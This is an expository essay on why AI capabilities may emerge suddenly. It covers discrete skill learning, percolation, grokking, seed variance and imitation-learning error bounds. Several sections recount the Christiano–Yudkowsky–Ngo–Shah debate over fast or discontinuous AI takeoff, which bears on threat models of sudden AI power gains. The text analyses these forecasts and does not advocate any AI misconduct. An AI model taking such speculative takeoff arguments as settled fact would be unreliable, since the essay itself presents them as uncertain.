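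*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model often predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training time. The alternative Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another, predicts that the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results. But if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k, both models imply that a larger network does no better than a small one, which is clearly wrong. Discrete skills remain a possible explanation for why loss falls smoothly, but the details of how networks acquire them are unsettled.

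### Tasks that need several skills

Suppose a four-option exam question requires the skills ranked 2, 5 and 10 in the table, and having only some of them doesn't help. A model learns the second skill after 4 units of training and the fifth after 25, but still guesses and gets 25%. After 100 units it learns the tenth skill, and its score jumps to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by only 0.006 nats then, so someone watching the loss would have no reason to think anything had happened.

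If each skill is useful by itself, Michaud and colleagues expect gradual improvement when a task's skills are far apart on the list, and a breakthrough when they are close together or when there is only one. If the task requires every skill, the score jumps when the model learns the last one, regardless of spacing.

Because tasks can combine skills, learning a late skill can also matter more than learning an early one. A model with 10 skills has 45 pairs of them, so an eleventh skill could make 45 three-skill tasks possible. A model with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs, so the next skill could make 4,950 possible, even though it reduces the loss far less than the eleventh did. These counts are upper limits, because nobody wants most of these combinations and a model may need more training to combine the skills.

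A combined ability can appear suddenly even when a network learns each component skill gradually. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple synthetic pictures and tested them on combinations of concepts missing from the training data. The generators first memorised the training pictures, then learned to produce combinations that differed more and more from them. Their performance on a combination depended on the product of their abilities on the individual concepts, just as the success rates of separate steps multiply in a long task.

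Several tasks can also depend on one structure that a network must learn first. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an artificial language. Its sentences had to be grammatical and match entities with suitable properties, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split equally among ten classes, and each entity could have about 15% of its class's properties. A transformer saw new sentences at every training update and learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words.

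The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 updates. At around 1,000 updates, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects rose from nearly zero to perfect, and its performance on unscrambling and sentence-building rose suddenly soon afterwards. Its accuracy at matching descriptive words with entities stayed slightly above 10%, about what it would get by guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 updates, when it started to climb, eventually reaching 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memory alone could have given at most 20% at the start of this climb, and argue that the network had begun to infer pairs it had never seen.

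They explain the late climb by *percolation*, in which scattered links join into one large cluster. Each entity and each property is a dot, and a line connects two dots if the training text has paired them. If the text has described a man as walking and as stoic, and a lawyer as walking, then a path runs from the lawyer, through walking and the man, to being stoic. A model could therefore infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No path leads from the lawyer to ringing, because the text pairs ringing only with the telephone.

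When there are few lines, the dots form many small clusters and the text supports few such inferences. If E entities and K properties are joined at random, a large cluster starts to form at about √(E × K) lines. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that threshold is about 400 lines, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs. Just past the threshold, the large cluster grows in proportion to how far the density of lines exceeds the threshold density. Percolation therefore predicts a sharp bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump, which fits how accuracy on descriptions started to climb.

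Percolation theory also predicts when the bend should come. With the number of entities fixed, the training required should grow with the square root of the number of properties. This held for matching descriptions, which shows when the network has learned the shared structure. Unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions depends on that structure, but the training it required grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore doubled the training needed for matching but multiplied the training needed for unscrambling by eight. Lubana and colleagues could not explain the exponent of 1.5, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

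### Learning that the score shows late

As the transformer learned the grammar of the artificial language, it began to put more words in the right place, although it was still poor at unscrambling. Its scores on complete tasks rose suddenly, shortly after it had learned the rules those tasks depended on.

Grokking is an extreme example of a delay between learning and visible success. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of artificial problems, such as arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In some cases a network learned its training examples thoroughly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. The smaller the training set, the more training this took.

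In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters. When they plotted loss against this size, the curve resembled an L for training examples and a U for new ones. A network with large parameters can therefore fit its training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones until training has slowly shrunk the parameters to a size that works for both. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on the kind of artificial problem where it was first seen. Grokking therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the training and is not an unavoidable feature of the problems.

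Grokking is also an imperfect guide to pretraining. A network that groks sees the same few examples repeatedly and memorises them before it generalises. Lubana and colleagues gave their transformer new sentences at every update, as researchers usually do when studying emergence, and argue that explanations of grokking based on perfect memorisation are unlikely to apply in that setting. In pretraining too, however, a flat score can conceal a good deal of learning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes earlier work in which circuits formed gradually inside a grokking network while its accuracy stayed flat.

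Hong and Hong looked for a similar transition in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict a small collection of Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Early in training, the model's output changed from fragments to words. The average word length, the number of correct words and several vocabulary statistics all shifted at about the same point, but the loss curves showed no such break. This is weak evidence of an abrupt internal change, because it comes from one tiny model and counting correct words gives no credit for partly correct ones.

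### From one training run to a larger model

Induction heads, grokking and the stages of Lubana's artificial language all appear during training, but people who use released models see only the difference between one finished model and the next. If both models were trained well past the point where an ability appears, users see no jump, however abruptly each model learned it. They see a jump if the smaller model's training ended before that point, or if the smaller model could never have learned the ability.

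Research on induction heads shows how a steady increase in training could abruptly give a network a new circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training can change its parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the formation of an induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. If a training run stops a little before the head forms, the model lacks the circuit but would gain it with somewhat more training. It is unknown whether this relationship holds in large models, which have many more layers and train on ordinary text.

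### When the random seed decides

Two networks of the same size, trained for the same time on the same data, can end up with different abilities. A number called the *seed* determines the random initial parameters and the random order of the training data. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing a single initial parameter by about one ten-billionth can have as much effect as choosing new values for all of them. Michaud and colleagues warned that some of the sharp drops they saw on individual tokens might be noise of this kind, because they had only one run at each model size.

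In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the random seed matters. They trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, some networks handled the longer sums well and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score among those networks. But the most common score jumped from low to high at one size.

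Suppose that failed training runs score 5% and successful ones 90%, and that the chance of success at five successive network sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises by 17 percentage points at each step, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains only one network at each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. There is a 57% chance that the scores jump once and stay high, and a 41% chance that a network fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found that, in practice, performance on the same task could appear to improve smoothly or emerge suddenly, depending on the seed.

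Part of the change was truly abrupt. One-layer networks added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the networks were. Zhao and colleagues found that success became possible quite suddenly at three layers or, when they varied width instead of depth, at two attention heads per layer. The most common score across runs jumped only at larger sizes, so someone with a single run at each size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for the size at which it becomes possible.

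The two clusters didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. They remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with two Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10% questions, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, which is the score for guessing. With more than 20% questions, every copy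 reached roughly the guessing level or better. Copies of the larger model did so reliably with only 10% questions. The ability they gained was thus mostly answering in the right format, which is much simpler than knowing the answers.

Small transformers trained from scratch on English grammar learned different rules depending on the random seed. The training examples fitted both the correct rule for forming questions, which depends on sentence structure, and a superficial rule based on word order. Most three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on examples that told the rules apart. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

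Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a frontier model, so it isn't known how often the seed determines whether such a model gains a practically important ability. In the addition and multiple-choice experiments, most runs succeeded once the network or training set was large enough, so the seed mattered most over a limited range of sizes. For abilities that behave this way, a lucky run would bring a breakthrough forward by a model or two, and an unlucky one would delay it.

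## Why measures that nobody optimises can jump

Induction heads form during pretraining because copying from earlier text lowers the loss. Running a shop well doesn't lower the loss, so a base model can get better at it only through skills that also help predict text. Such an ability may hardly improve for years and then improve quickly once somebody starts to train or select for it. The best-known example is human evolution, which people also cite as evidence that AI will make sudden gains.

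### The argument from human evolution

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum post, describes evolution as the evidence people usually give for discontinuous progress in AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Human brains developed gradually from those of ape-like ancestors, over only a few million years.
2. Humans are nevertheless far better than any other ape at technology, science and culture.
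3. The gradual change in brains caused this huge difference in ability.
4. AI systems resemble brains in this respect, so a gradual change in them could also cause a huge difference in ability.

AI Impacts doubts the third premise, because humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to innovations such as language, which let a group share what its members discover. A person who had to work everything out alone would not build a rocket either. But a modest change in brains could still have caused a large jump by letting knowledge accumulate.

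A narrower version of the argument is that if humans differ from other apes mainly in having bigger brains, more computing hardware might bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that developers would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement unused, so they would already be running their systems on a great deal of hardware by the time those systems reached any given level. A jump could happen only if the opportunity to use more hardware appeared suddenly.

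### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which disputes the fourth premise. He argued that AI's effects on the world will build up continuously, because before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one. He still expected the change to be fast. He thought the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

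Christiano argues that human evolution only looks like a counterexample, because natural selection was favouring other things. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution may never have favoured simple changes that could have made chimpanzees much better at all three. Natural selection does not favour a skill because it will help remote descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if the group gains a lot. But as a species and its surroundings change, the benefit of a skill can rise quickly, and selection can begin to favour it.

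Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gave the name *changing selection pressures* to the argument that progress is continuous on whatever a process optimises and can be very rapid on everything else. On this view, usefulness should rise fairly smoothly because AI developers will optimise for it.

AI Impacts makes a similar point. Evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear whether humans surpass earlier hominids on that measure by an unusual margin. If evolution had always selected for human-like success, it would probably at some point have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to think the human jump had causes specific to evolution. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns disappears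 when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Humans found a way around that loss, which AI developers never faced in the same form because they can copy a trained model exactly and reuse its training data.

The history of technology supports the principle only as a tendency. Chess ratings never made a large jump while programmers were trying to raise them, but explosive power made an enormous one with nuclear weapons, even though weapons designers were trying to increase it. Optimising a measure makes sudden gains less likely because people find and use small improvements as they go, but a discovery that doesn't build on small improvements can still produce a jump.

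### A toy model of switched selection

Suppose that developers give each model two scores, one for predicting text and one for running a small shop. In each round they make four variants of the current model and keep the one with the best prediction score. Both scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among the variants. The best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so the prediction score rises by about 10 points a round. The shop score rises as well, but only as far as the two scores are correlated:

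gain in shop score = ρ × gain in prediction score

ρ is the correlation between the two scores across the variants. If ρ is 0.1, the shop score rises by 1 point a round. After round 20, the developers start keeping the variant with the best shop score instead.

| Round | Score used for selection | Prediction score | Shop score | Shop gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | prediction | 100 | 10 | 1 |
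| 20 | prediction | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| 21 | shop | 201 | 30 | 10 |
| 25 | shop | 205 | 70 | 10 |
| 30 | shop | 210 | 120 | 10 |

The shop score now rises 1/ρ times as fast, which here means ten times, although the developers work no harder. If the correlation were 0.5, it would rise only twice as fast. Progress on prediction slows from 10 points a round to 1, so anyone watching only that score would think progress had stalled just as the shop began to do well.

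The switch makes the curve steeper without creating a vertical step, but users who saw only the models from rounds 20 and 30 would see a jump from 20 to 120. If each round takes a month, that is a discontinuity of seven and a half years of progress at the earlier rate.

Developers need not ignore the shop completely before the switch. Suppose that from the start they keep the variant with the highest value of prediction score + w × shop score, where w is the weight they give to the shop. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gains per round are

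prediction: 10(1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

shop: 10(ρ + w) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

With ρ still at 0.1, this gives:

| Weight on the shop (w) | Prediction gain per round | Shop gain per round | Increase in shop slope after a full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1.3-fold |

A weight of 0.2 nearly triples progress on the shop and reduces progress on prediction by only about 2%. Even weak selection for usefulness can therefore make the effect of a later change of objective much smaller, provided that developers can measure usefulness.

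The model assumes that gains never get harder to find, which may make progress look smoother than it would be. After 20 rounds in which nobody optimised the shop score, it would probably have more easy improvements left than the prediction score, so a real switch could bring a steeper rise than the model shows. The correlation might also fall over time if there were no more skills to learn that help with both tasks, and the shop score could then stay almost flat before the switch.

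### What AI developers select for

Christiano's reply gives reason to expect smooth gains in usefulness only while developers optimise for usefulness. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* states this condition explicitly, saying that AI developers will *always* be optimising for something like scientific ability, so AI will not go through the change in selection pressures that human ancestors did.

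Pretraining alone doesn't meet this condition, because it optimises text prediction, which leaves out much of what practical work requires. Lourie, Hu and Cho found irregular results on most downstream tasks, as one would expect from the principle, although the tests themselves caused some of the irregularity.

However, developers also choose the data, architectures and training methods, and they have good reason to abandon a method that lowers the loss but produces models nobody wants. These choices are also optimisation, at a higher level than the training run. Christiano relied on this distinction. He accepted that the skills favoured by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, often shift during training, but he denied that such a shift happens to the machine-learning community as a whole.

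Selection by developers is much coarser than training. A training run adjusts the parameters a very large number of times, while developers can compare far fewer models. The gain from comparing more models grows slowly, because the best of ten candidates averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Developers also need to see differences between the candidates. If every candidate bankrupts the shop in its first week, they have little basis for preferring one and will probably choose by something easier to measure. If an easier test has a correlation of only 0.5 with real results, selecting by the test gives half the gain that selecting by the results would.

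These choices accumulate, however, because developers keep methods that worked and copy one another's. Usefulness has therefore had some influence on AI systems for as long as people have tried to sell or use them. Commercial developers also train models on human feedback or the results of tasks, so training itself partly optimises for usefulness. A sudden gain of this kind is therefore most likely in work that is expensive to test and that no existing model can do even partly. It is least likely where developers can cheaply compare every new model with the last, as they can in writing short programs.

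### Could developers repeat evolution's oversight?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, split Christiano's argument into two questions. He first asked whether simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and put the probability at 50%. He then asked whether humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AI systems, and put the probability at 30%. If Christiano's argument depends on both answers being yes, and the answers are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding by Ngo's estimates.

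Ngo drew a weaker conclusion. He called his estimates very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. When a commenter did the multiplication, Ngo replied that each further level of the debate made him less confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

The answer to the chimpanzee question also depends on what counts as "simple", since humans did evolve from ape-like ancestors. In the discussion under his post, Ngo said he meant changes that moderately strong selection for culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years. If such changes exist, they could have produced culture, but evolution was selecting for other things. If they don't, the sudden human gain reflects something about minds themselves, and AI developers might run into it too.

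Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to evolution not having selected for it directly, which is the explanation that fits Christiano's view. Language is useless to a speaker without listeners, and listeners have to worry about deception. Yet animals have evolved many altruistic behaviours despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among close relatives, so Ngo found it odd that culture had not spread in the same way.

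He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until a species has strong general and social skills. One reason is that a skill can spread much further when copying becomes slightly more reliable. Suppose that individuals learn a skill from one another in a chain, that each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability f, and that the chain ends at the first failure. The expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − f), which is 10 when f is 90%, 20 when f is 95%, and 100 when f is 99%. For the same reason, a small reduction in errors can greatly extend the tasks an AI model can finish. Culture could therefore become valuable quite abruptly for a species whose memory and social skills improved steadily, even if evolution had been selecting for culture the whole time.

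A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of teachable skills could grow gradually even if each one became teachable suddenly. Ngo agreed the argument was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying matters more when one skill is a prerequisite for the next.

The remaining 15% went to the possibility that culture is too complex to acquire without strong general and social skills. For example, an infant's ability to learn a language may depend on earlier improvements in general cognition. This explanation and the one based on usefulness together received 55%, and both would allow sudden gains even under constant selection.

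Ngo was more doubtful that AI developers would avoid long oversights. He gave the example of the field dismissing neural networks after *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on the limits of such networks. A late discovery might also have a larger effect. If a new idea adds a fixed amount of performance, it matters less as compute grows. But if it multiplies what compute can do, it adds more to a stronger system. Doubling performance adds 10 units to a system at 10 and 1,000 units to a system at 1,000. Ngo was very uncertain, but he thought that new ideas in AI had probably moved from adding towards multiplying.

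He also thought developers might know what they wanted but still fail to train for it, because good feedback or suitable training environments are hard to provide. He called this *capabilities misspecification*. For example, he suggested that developers might train systems on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need high intelligence and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, as they had with GPT-3. The training would then not be selecting for usefulness, so the developers' intention to make useful AI would do little to prevent a jump.

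Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that evolution wasn't selecting for culture at all, so it shouldn't be treated as a poor optimiser that had missed something. He compared evolution to a physicist who studies a lot of physics and only later takes up abstract algebra, because a research problem requires it. The physicist learns algebra unusually fast, so a graph of their skill in algebra would show a sharp rise, but nobody would call the earlier years a failed attempt to learn it.

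Even if people were as bad at optimising as evolution, Shah would still expect continuous progress as long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness. To persuade him otherwise, a critic of Christiano such as Ngo would have to argue that people are not selecting for the relevant abilities. Ngo replied that culture eventually contributes a great deal to reproductive success, so one could equally say that evolution optimised badly for fitness.

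Ngo and Shah disagree partly about words, but they also expected different outcomes in one of Ngo's thought experiments. In it, people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress about as uneven as that of human ancestors. Shah's condition also matters for AI, because developers can select for a distant goal only if they can recognise partial progress towards it.

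### Yudkowsky's response

On 22 November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree mainly about what the human case shows. Yudkowsky accepted that general ability should develop at least somewhat differently if people optimise for it, but not that it should therefore develop smoothly.

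In his view, chimpanzees are of little practical use because their abilities are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no animal's ancestors needed. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be general enough for these sciences too. Since evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to open up many new fields at once. That would be a fact about how minds can work, whatever evolution had been selecting for.

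Yudkowsky called the opposing case an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and AI development shows that AI might not repeat the human jump but doesn't by itself show what shape its progress will take. He pointed to AlphaGo, which in his account added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance, although others dispute the size of that jump. The example is awkward for Christiano because AlphaGo's developers were directly optimising Go performance.

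Christiano had framed his reply partly in terms of probability. If his story about selection was plausible to begin with, a human jump was fairly likely even if intelligence is no more prone to jumps than other technologies are, so the jump is only weak evidence that intelligence is special. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% chance that intelligence is inherently jumpy, which would have made a human jump certain. If intelligence is not jumpy, the human jump happened only if Christiano's story is true. If that story has a prior probability of 50%, seeing the jump raises the 20% to 33%. If its prior probability is 10%, the 20% rises to 71%. Yudkowsky answered that theories devised to explain away a few inconvenient cases often deserve a low prior. How strongly the human example counts as evidence therefore depends heavily on how likely the selection story would have seemed to someone who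 had never heard of humans.

Christiano did not consider his own argument conclusive. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in one year without first doubling over a four-year period.

In another conversation, Yudkowsky argued that even an investor with foresight could overlook general intelligence. An investor who wanted faster runners would improve the muscles and tendons of cheetahs, because humans needed an enormous amount of accumulated intelligence before they could build anything faster. Christiano objected that humans are good at breeding animals, so their intelligence would have helped such an investor long before anyone could build a car. For AI, he thought the important question was whether systems well short of general intelligence can already help with work people do, such as trying out robot designs. If so, developers have a commercial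 reason to keep improving that usefulness. Otherwise, general ability may grow for years as a by-product of other goals, with nobody selecting for its eventual uses.

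## Why a model trained only to predict text may fail at practical work

Suppose developers only pretrain larger models on more text, and nobody selects for usefulness. The models will get better at predicting what people write about shops, negotiations and laboratories, but they may remain poor at running a shop, negotiating or doing an experiment. There are five possible causes, and they matter for sudden gains because their remedies differ. Some weaknesses should fade as the prediction loss falls. Others might last until somebody changes the training or the software around the model, and could then disappear quickly.

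### Decisive choices barely affect the loss

The loss on a token falls by one nat when the model makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose one token in 100,000, such as a digit in a drug dose, decides whether a piece of work succeeds, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats. The average loss over all 100,000 tokens falls by only 0.000045 nats, although the chance of success rises from 1% to 90%.

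Raising the probability of one common token in a hundred from 0.5 to 0.502 would lower the model's mean loss by the same amount. About 0.06% more compute would also do it under the illustrative scaling law used earlier, which has an exponent of 0.05 and a reducible loss of 1.5 nats. Because training responds to the loss, it does not favour the dose over the common token.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives a more everyday example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model must choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that always picks the right pronoun improves on one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is about 0.69 nats), but any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. He estimates that subtler errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive,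 add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

A model trained only to predict text is more likely to fail at a practical task when the key decision requires something that rarely helps predict other text. If choosing the right dose of a drug takes only arithmetic and careful reading, for example, the model will learn those skills anyway, because they help predict thousands of other tokens. But if the dose depends on a fact or habit that is useful almost nowhere else, the model will learn it late or never.

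### Work that nobody wrote down

Text about most jobs is mostly description, commentary and advice. It seldom records the steps somebody took, what they saw before each step and what happened next. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares pretraining on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He thinks pretraining teaches a model to write persuasively about the game without teaching it to win.

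Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work itself and huge amounts of it are public. Reed suggests imagining how slowly AI coding would have improved if the internet had never existed, and claims that most other kinds of work are in that position now. More efficient learning would not help where there is no data to learn from. He calls parts of this argument a guess, and he probably overstates how often the relevant data is entirely missing. A model can infer much that no text spells out. For example, the transformer trained on Lubana's artificial language matched entities with properties that never appeared with them in its training data.

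AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a model pretrained on the entire public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably. To fix this, developers build simulated environments in which the model can practise a narrow set of tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that a developer may, for example, have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

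### Predicting an answer and choosing one

If 70% of the people who answer a question online get it wrong in the same way, and the other 30% get it right, a model that minimises its loss will give the popular wrong answer a probability of 70%. The model will be wrong 70% of the time if it samples its answer, and every time if it picks the most likely one. More compute won't fix this, because 70% is the correct prediction of what people write.

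The blogger nostalgebraist (nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*) describes much of language modelling as predicting the mistakes the current writer would make and reproducing them. A model's results on an ordinary prompt can therefore badly understate its ability. His evidence includes GPT-3's results on standard language tests. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most of the tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 had far more ability than these results showed, or its extra size had added very little.

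In a comment on the same post, janus, another writer on language models, reported testing GPT-3 on sorting lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain language and 50% when the prompt added ten solved examples. When janus laid the request out like documentation for a Python program, without any examples, it succeeded 76% of the time. The layout added no information about how to sort, so GPT-3 had a *latent ability*, something a model could do with a better setup or a little more training but doesn't do as it stands.

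*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, traces the problem to how pretraining works. A language model produces part of a clever plan mainly because people write such things in similar circumstances. The model need not have compared the plan with alternatives.

Byrnes uses invented odds of producing a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much each kind of training contributes. The odds are 1 in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback about which answers are good, and 30% after *outcome training*, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded by the result. Pretraining multiplies the odds by 10^47 and the later training multiplies them by only 300, so Byrnes credits pretraining with nearly all of the ability. But someone who needs the proof would see almost all of the improvement in the last two stages. If real models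 are similar, pretraining can supply most of a model's ability while leaving it nearly useless, and a comparatively small amount of further training can then produce a large practical gain.

### Drifting away from the examples

In *imitation learning*, a learner uses records of an expert's actions to learn to act as the expert did in the same situations. Pretraining is a special case in which the experts are writers and each token is an action. The records cover only the situations that experts got into. A mistake can put the learner in a situation that no expert would have caused, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

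Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. ε is the learner's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over situations the expert encounters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the learner's extra cost, compared with the expert's, by the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. The T² arises because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can raise the cost of up to T steps after it. The bound never needs to be larger than T because the total cost cannot exceed T.

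The table uses an ε of 0.001 and a penalty of 1 for each wrong step. The middle columns compare a learner that recovers immediately after a mistake with one that never recovers.

| Steps (T) | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a task tenfold, from 10 steps to 100, multiplies the unrecovered errors by almost 90. This bound describes how much goes wrong after a mistake, whereas the formula q^n gives the chance of finishing a long task without one.

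The total error grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to undo and the learner's error rate is low in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for achieving this called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections as well as the original records. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Ordinary text contains few such corrections, because people seldom write about how to recover from a mistake that only a language model would make.

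For years, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that pure imitation was unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the error need not grow with the square of the length. They assume that the learner minimises the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining, that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and that at least one of the models it could learn would copy the expert exactly. They also assume that the total payoff for the task lies between 0 and some number R. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

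shortfall in payoff ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of models the learner could choose between and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of the maximum payoff, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step carries its own payoff, R grows with the length and so does the shortfall, but only in proportion.

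The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. A longer demonstration contains more of the expert's decisions, so the same number of demonstrations can teach the learner to make fewer errors per step. Suppose a trained learner has a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path at some point in the task, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. Its error rate per step is about 0.0001 for the shorter task and 0.00001 for the longer one. The bound T²ε is then 1 for the shorter task and 10 for the longer one, so it grows in proportion to the task's length.

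Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. Their results on text generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut. The theory is also less favourable to imitation when experts vary in what they do, as writers do. If each step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations an imitator needs can then still grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

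In practical work, the most doubtful assumption is that the learner could copy the expert exactly. A shopkeeper who drops a supplier after a tense phone call may leave a record of the decision but not of the call, and a model trained only on the text cannot reproduce the rule behind the decision. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token prediction gets worse as sequences grow longer when no available model matches the source of the data. Drift is therefore most serious where the written record is thin. It may also be fixable without better records, since earlier errors in the context did not disrupt the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

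### Making the same mistake next week

A person who runs a shop badly in the first week can change what they do in the second. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it will repeat its mistakes unless something in its context corrects them. Suppose a person and a model start with the same number of recurring errors, and the person eliminates a tenth of their remaining errors each week. After a year, the person makes about 0.4% of the original errors, while the model still makes all of them.

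Ng suggests that learning continuously from feedback may be one reason people can handle far more kinds of task than models can, despite having read much less. Notes and saved records help a model somewhat, because it can pick up patterns from its context. But the notes are useful only if the model writes down the right lesson and applies it later, and it must have learned those skills somewhere too.

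A developer can improve a fixed model between versions by collecting the results of its work and training on them. Robotics researcher Sergey Levine described this plan in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Once a robot is competent enough to be worth using, it can improve from the experience it gathers on the job. Levine cares less about when robots will be finished than about when this cycle begins. If he is right, progress could be slow until robots are just good enough to be useful, and much faster afterwards.

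### Gwern's case for prediction

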